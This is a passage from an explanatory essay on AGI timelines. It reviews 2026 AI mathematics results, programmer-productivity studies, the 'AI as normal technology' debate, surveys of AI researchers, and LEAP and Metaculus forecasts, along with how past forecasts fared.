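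This is a serious argument about what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on what machines can do. A system that finds true theorems too complicated for anyone to follow is, if anything, more alarming than one whose results people can understand. The proof may also become easier to follow. A version posted on 25 November had 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed this version.

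### Hundreds of problems, mostly with one prompt each

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

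One manuscript settles a previously open version of Hilbert's tenth problem. It proves that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers.

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress worth reporting on 372 of them, or about 9%. Of those 372, it fully solved 63% (roughly 234) and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted, a surprisingly high rate for problems that specialists had failed to solve.

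OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

These manuscripts weaken Marcus's objection about guidance but don't remove it. For most of them, no expert like Alpöge guided the AI, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how many useful hints the others contained. The result closest to the Riemann hypothesis also did not come from the usual procedure. It proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in counting the primes below 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, about a billion times as much as the Riemann hypothesis allows. Leech and colleagues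 take OpenAI's remark about the procedure to mean that this proof needed far more than three hours of computing. By late 2026, AI could solve many open problems unaided, but the hardest ones still seemed to need either much more computing or an expert's guidance.

People had also already judged each of the 4,000 problems worth solving and stated it precisely, which is a large part of research in fields where problems are less clearly defined. The range of topics shows that the model is general within mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about work in which the goal is unclear.

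The manuscripts had no immediate economic value either. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical uses for any of them. He has no doubt that uses would emerge if mathematicians understood the new ideas. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave that job to AI as well.

### What happens to programmers' output

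AI should affect software before the rest of the economy, because the models are good at code and programmers adopted them quickly. METR measured the effect on programmers' speed in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it.

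The tools in that trial are now far out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second METR trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though neither result clearly differed from zero. METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers had become so reluctant to work without AI that they kept the tasks they most wanted it for out of the trial.

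*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is impressive, though developers under such an order can sometimes raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

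Much of the gap between activity and releases could exist because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose that coding takes up 36% of that work, and design, review, testing and discussion take up the other 64%. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 times as long, so developers can put out 30% more of them. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. These shares are invented, and other explanations are possible, such as developers producing more code that nobody needed.

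A system as general as Clerk, the imaginary professional that does all desk work, would also speed up the other 64%. If such a gap persists, it is some evidence that AI is better at one part of the job than at the whole. It is not conclusive, because managers may not yet trust AI with the other parts, even if it could do them well.

AI's effect on the economy as a whole is hard to see. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is about the average since the 1940s, and at the low end of the range for the past two years. But ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a gain from AI. If programmers produced 2% of national output and AI made them 30% more productive, total output would rise by only 0.6%, probably over several years.

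### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a general explanation for why impressive systems have modest effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and will stay under human control. By "normal" they don't mean trivial, since few inventions have mattered more than electricity. They separate four stages:

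1. **Invention.** Researchers develop new methods, such as more capable language models. This can happen quickly.
2. **Products.** Developers turn the methods into tools that are reliable enough for a particular job. Self-driving cars, for instance, gave impressive demonstrations many years before anyone could safely sell rides in them.
3. **Adoption.** People and firms learn to use the tools. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, adoption is slow, partly because regulators want it to be.
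4. **Institutional change.** Organisations, laws and jobs adapt to get the full benefit. Factories gained little from electric motors while owners merely swapped them for steam engines. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned whole factories around the motors.

Each stage can only move so fast, so faster invention does not bring equally fast economic change. If Clerk went on sale tomorrow, an accounting firm would have to connect it to its clients' records, find out what mistakes it makes, decide who signs the tax returns and persuade an insurer to cover them. The tax authority might need new rules on who is liable. Productivity statistics might barely change for years, even though Clerk would already meet LEAP's definition of AGI.

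Slow growth is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks generality. Rapid adoption would not be strong evidence of generality either, since spreadsheets spread to almost every office without being intelligent. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no level of capability would set off sudden economic effects, so governments and businesses would learn little about what to do from an announcement of AGI.

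Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap between code and releases, as one would expect on this view. The firm that He and colleagues studied fits this view less well, because its managers ordered a doubling and apparently got one. Adoption might be fast where the product is digital and the employer insists, but hospitals and courts are unlikely to adopt AI the way software firms do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control also relies on gradual change. They expect firms to avoid uncontrollable systems because these are bad for business, and they expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. People would then have years to notice and correct failures.

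### When AI companies are their own customers

The usual reply is that AI can transform AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy. A company that uses its own model to build the next one is inventor, developer and customer at once, so it does not have to persuade an insurer or wait for new tax rules. If the model made research much faster, the company could build several more generations before other professions, such as accounting, had adapted to the first.

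Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the events of 2026 make this urgent. He argues that the fields in which AI has advanced most (mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity) have much in common with AI research, so he expects that within months AI will be good enough at AI research to start a loop of self-improvement. Williams also thinks the Riemann proof resembles the mathematical work of making models more capable, but says nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

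Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that AI research has bottlenecks too. Experiments need computing power, and developers often discover a model's flaws only when people use it for real work. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 also suggests that people were still essential to the loop in late 2026. But these points concern how fast the loop runs, which the four-stage argument alone does not establish. A superintelligence might also become powerful before hospitals and accountants adopted it.

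In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, uses "strong AGI" for AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail at everyday tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

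Both sides expect fairly ordinary economic effects until strong AGI arrives, so productivity figures cannot show which of them is right. A more useful measure would be how much the latest models speed up research inside AI companies, and whether the gain grows with each generation. METR's experience suggests that this would have to be measured by experiment, since staff estimates could be badly wrong.

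## What surveys of AI researchers show

Several groups have asked AI researchers when they expect AGI, because test scores and productivity figures don't give a date for it. The research organisation AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys, led by Katja Grace, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, reports the results of the last two, but the newest answers date from October 2023, before companies had released any reasoning models.

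AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. A RAND report from early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers who took part in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which is a view about policy rather than a forecast.

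### How the AI Impacts surveys work

In 2023 AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It emailed 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, or 15%. It offered everyone $50 after a pilot suggested that payment would bring in more replies (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and got 738 replies, or 17%.

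The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents asked this question estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. A separate group answered similar questions about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

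Either way, each person gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the date a typical researcher would give. For example, suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 15%, 35%, 95% and 100%. The average is 50%, although three of the five think HLMI by then is unlikely.

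| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 respondents put full automation of occupations 69 years after HLMI. It should be feasible no later than HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts decided at random who got which question, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

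Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions did differ in other ways. Only the people who forecast HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, the other group had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has pictured a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

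Some respondents may also have answered about what employers would let machines do instead of what machines could do. The survey told people to "think feasibility, not adoption", yet Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and respondents could easily have made the same mistake.

Works that report a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, which is for tasks. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) checked 20 works citing the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations.

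### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the question mattered too. These are the median answers from 2023, meaning that half of the people who got each question answered higher and half lower:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% |

A person who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years, but the median answer to that question was 30%. When Grace and her colleagues combined the answers separately for each form of the question, the average probability of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years for respondents asked for years, and after 34 years for those asked for probabilities. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

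One possible reason is that people asked for a year choose one they can easily imagine, whereas people asked for a probability can just answer "0%". Neither form of the question is obviously right, so there is no good way to tell which group's answers are closer to what researchers believe.

AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. So AI researchers seem to expect human-level machines in 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on whether the question is about their own area, all tasks or all occupations.

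Most of the respondents had probably never settled on a date for HLMI and came up with one on the spot. Only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. The wording of a question would not so easily sway people with firm views, just as someone who knows their age gives consistent answers whether a form asks for their age or their year of birth.

This makes the exact dates unreliable, but changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. The forecast for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts had expanded the survey to more conferences and a journal by then, but researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Researchers therefore probably did change their minds, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

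Researchers also disagreed widely. According to Adamczewski, one large group thought full automation was almost certain to be feasible by 2100, and another thought it almost certain not to be. He prefers to pool the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations and take the median probability for each year, which gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This range is more useful than any single date. The 2073 date is a compromise between two very different sets of answers, and he has little confidence that the median is better than the average.

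### Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey

A decade before, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when they expected HLMI, defined as a machine that could do most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. This is a much lower standard than AI Impacts uses, since the machine need not be cheaper than people or able to do every job. Müller and Bostrom later regretted not saying whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Clerk, the imaginary system that does only desk work, might qualify on only one of these readings.

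They ran the survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

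The overall figure of 2040 depends heavily on the people at the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the replies and were committed to the idea that the field should pursue general intelligence. The most cited authors are probably a better guide to what leading researchers thought, although only 29 of them replied. Their median was 2050.

Few people in any group thought HLMI impossible. About 4% answered that its probability would never reach 50%, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out when they calculated the dates. They also describe a 2006 poll at Dartmouth College in which 41% of respondents thought machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The two polls don't show that opinion changed, because different people took part and simulating every aspect of intelligence is a harder goal than doing most jobs.

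Müller and Bostrom warn that experts tend to predict human-level AI in about 25 years whenever they are asked. The figure in their own survey was about 27 years, and the 2023 figure for HLMI was 24. But the 2016 and 2022 figures were 45 and 38 years, so the pattern does not always hold.

Both surveys also asked how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. In 2012–13 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within two years and a 75% chance that it would arrive within thirty. The 2023 survey set a higher standard, machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and its medians were 10% and 60%. Most researchers therefore did not expect superintelligence within two years of HLMI, but thought it would probably arrive within thirty.

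### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey whose respondents seem much more sceptical. According to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), 76% of the 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Critics of AI companies often cite this result as if three-quarters of researchers thought AGI was far away.

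But the AAAI question is only about whether one method will work, while the AI Impacts question is about when HLMI will arrive by any method. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing HLMI by 2047. If scaling fails, she thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will build HLMI by then with a better method. Her overall probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. She would count among the 76% in the AAAI survey, and her forecast would still be slightly earlier than the AI Impacts average. AI researchers spend their careers looking for new methods, so it would be odd if they assumed nobody would find any.

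The AAAI result is evidence against the view that companies only need to build bigger versions of their models, but researchers have not been especially good at picking the right method in advance. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and let people choose several, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, which all of today's leading systems use.

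### Who takes part

With a response rate of 15%, the survey's average could be far from the average for everyone invited. Suppose the people who replied gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, but those who didn't reply would have given it 30%. The average for everyone invited would then be 33%.

AI Impacts took sensible precautions against over-representing researchers who worry about AI. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which gave them no obvious reason to reply more often than others, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Some critics suspected that the 2022 survey attracted worried researchers because it carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. AI Impacts had tried several combinations of logos and found that they made little difference to the response rate, though this was not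 a careful experiment.

Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI sooner than others, so their lower response rate probably made the forecast slightly too late. These comparisons are reassuring, but they can't rule out that people who replied held different opinions from people who didn't, even if the two groups were alike in every way AI Impacts could check.

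Self-selected groups can give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in their AI careers, who used the same definition of HLMI. Half of them expected it by 2030. They probably answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, which may explain part of the difference, but people who volunteer to forecast AI progress are also likely to expect a lot of it.

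### Whether people who build AI can predict it

AI researchers know which problems are holding their own work back, and they may notice sooner than others when a method starts to succeed. But a forecast for 2047 also depends on corporate investment, chip supply and government policy, which a researcher may know little about. Experts in other fields have often forecast poorly. AI Impacts does not select people for their forecasting record, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes skilled forecasters. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that Grace herself thinks such guesses are only weak evidence.

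Progress in mathematics partly tests these forecasts. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. Even if AI had been able to write the novel the day after the survey closed, that gap would have put the mathematics in 2043. AI reached that point in 2026, when OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof by computer and certified it. A 50% date allows for an early arrival, but the respondents were still badly wrong about which skill would be harder.

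For 15 of the 18 tasks that had also appeared in the 2016 survey, the newer forecasts were later than the old ones, even though researchers had brought forward the date at which they expected machines to be able to do everything. These mixed changes don't show that researchers are always too cautious or that HLMI will come well before 2047.

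## What panels of forecasters predict, and how their predictions have fared

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and the forecasting site Metaculus also ask when AGI will arrive, but they collect many shorter-term predictions too, and the outcomes of some are already known.

### Who is on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The institute says that about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament.

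Panelists get a new set of questions, or "wave", every month. For many questions they give a range as well as a best guess. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers make similar forecasts. Superforecasters mostly agree with these experts but expect slightly less progress, and the public expects even less. People within each group disagree widely, however. When LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

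### Eighty per cent, and then a date

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated the year, assuming this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

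The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". But that date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. To include it, multiply each probability by 0.8:

| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Because 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the date is roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058.

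This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose that three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of its arriving by 2050, if it does arrive, at 20%, 50% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 40% and 27%, so the median is 27%. Real experts are probably more consistent, since someone who is confident that AGI will come is also likely to expect it sooner. If the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, multiplying the medians would give the exact median.

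LEAP's 40% chance by 2050 is lower than the 2023 AI Impacts survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. This is odd, because HLMI includes physical work and the AI Impacts respondents answered before any company had released a reasoning model. The difference may be partly because AI Impacts averages people's probabilities, so a confident minority can make the date earlier, whereas LEAP reports medians.

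The published highlights of the next two waves contain no new date for AGI. Wave 9 was mainly about catastrophes and other harms, and Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026, was about benefits.

### Predicting how the panel will vote

LEAP's first wave described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert's estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute originally misreported as the chance that the world would most resemble that scenario.

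*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the difference matters. An expert might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 75% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% otherwise. Her best estimate of the vote is then 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 23%. A second expert might think rapid progress has only a 5% chance, and expect 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% otherwise, which also gives 23%. The two experts give the same answer, although one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does.

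Some panelists probably also misread the question, which was more than three pages long. One superforecaster admitted that he had. It is therefore hard to know what the 23% measures.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its staff defended asking experts to predict a vote, saying that they can count the votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked experts for their own view, which seems the better design.

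Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. A panelist who expected less had no suitable option, and may have come to see the middle scenario as more normal than it was.

The AGI question in Wave 8 is clearer, because panelists gave the probability of a majority vote instead of guessing its size. But their answers are still forecasts of the panel's opinion. If most panelists took five years to accept that AGI had arrived, the correct answer would be five years after its arrival.

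### How much LEAP expects AI to change

LEAP also asks how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. In Wave 8, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8, 24% at Level 9 and 11% at Level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity.

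Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their forecast by a point or less, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Experts saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more. They also expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, but thought people would be hardly any more satisfied with their lives.

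Five per cent growth would be extraordinary for a rich country but modest for a world in which machines can do everything people can. Some panelists may doubt that even very capable AI would spread quickly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Narayanan co-wrote LEAP's white paper.

### What Metaculus users expect

Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus. Users enter probabilities for a range of dates, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It has two main questions on AGI, both from 2020. Matthew Barnett's question is the one with four tests, including the model car. The other, by a user called Anthony (2020), is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its tests are easier and include no robotics. The system must pass for human in a text conversation, and it is also tested on ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of an American college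 entrance exam and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts once put general AI about 50 years away, but that this had fallen to about five years by 2025. The forecasts have since moved back and forth. The table uses saved copies of both questions, including Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* from December 2024, a Metaculus page from February 2025 and a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026.

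| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Middle half of the probability for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | 2027 to 2043 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | 2026 to 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 2028 to 2045 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2028 to 2036 |

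The median forecast date for general AI moved three years later during 2025 and most of the way back in 2026, so a single reading can be misleading. The range of likely dates changed more clearly, with the middle half of the probability narrowing from about 16 years in December 2024 to less than nine by the second half of 2026.

These forecasts also depend on someone running the tests and announcing the result. A company has little commercial reason to test whether its latest model can assemble a toy Ferrari, so the date on Metaculus could be later than when a system first had the necessary abilities.

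The median Metaculus forecast in the second half of 2026 is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But the mismatch suggests that people answer the questions without checking that their answers are consistent.

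The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts differ by much more than that. Metaculus users think there is a 75% chance that a system will pass Barnett's tests by October 2036, whereas LEAP's experts give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Different definitions explain some of the gap, because passing four tests could be much easier than outperforming professionals in every desk job. Self-selection among Metaculus users probably contributes too.

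### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

None of the dates forecast for AGI has arrived yet, so Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too little evidence to judge forecasters by. The best available evidence is how accurately the same kinds of people answered narrower questions about the nearer future.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. Four of its questions on AI have since resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

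| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate each time. Both overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and machines to capture at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

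LEAP's forecasts have had similar problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score represented five correct answers out of 15, so the error was less serious than it sounds.

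The median expert also expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

In Wave 8, panelists forecast the longest task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. But eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from 3.1, so even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach it in early 2027.

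### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, and they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd reports that a year later OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems.

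The experts thought the event more likely than not, and it happened, but their forecast was much less accurate on timing. A 60% chance spread evenly over about 15 years implies a chance of about 6% a year, or about 7% by the time of the Riemann proof. Most experts would presumably have put more of the probability in later years, when they expected AI to be better, so their implied chance was probably even lower.

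Other forecasters did no better. Todd, who is on the panel and had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He reports that AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, now published, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. According to Häggström, Metaculus users expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled in 2035 only days before Alpöge announced the proof. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Todd finds one person who was right, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose July 2025 prediction Gary Marcus had dismissed as "pure fantasy".

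### Why so many people were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test has doubled its score, though the gain looks tiny. Three more doublings would take it to 32%, so a forecast of two more points each year would be far too low.

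If the same people made the same mistakes about AGI, their dates are too late. Wave 8 also took place before most of the mathematical results of 2026, which may well have changed panelists' minds. Both are good reasons to expect AGI somewhat sooner than LEAP's forecast of the late 2050s.

But many of the missed benchmarks share a cause, the arrival of reasoning models, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Forecasters who failed to foresee that one development would get them all wrong. In addition, most of the questions concern mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest.

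The forecasters' record on the economy is mixed. They underestimated AI companies' sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. They also slightly underestimated the use of AI at work. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. LEAP's definition of AGI concerns whole occupations, so these results may be as relevant to it as the test scores are.

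### Predictions that came too early

People have also long made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but as of 2026 they still can't.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five, of which four had failed:

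- Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
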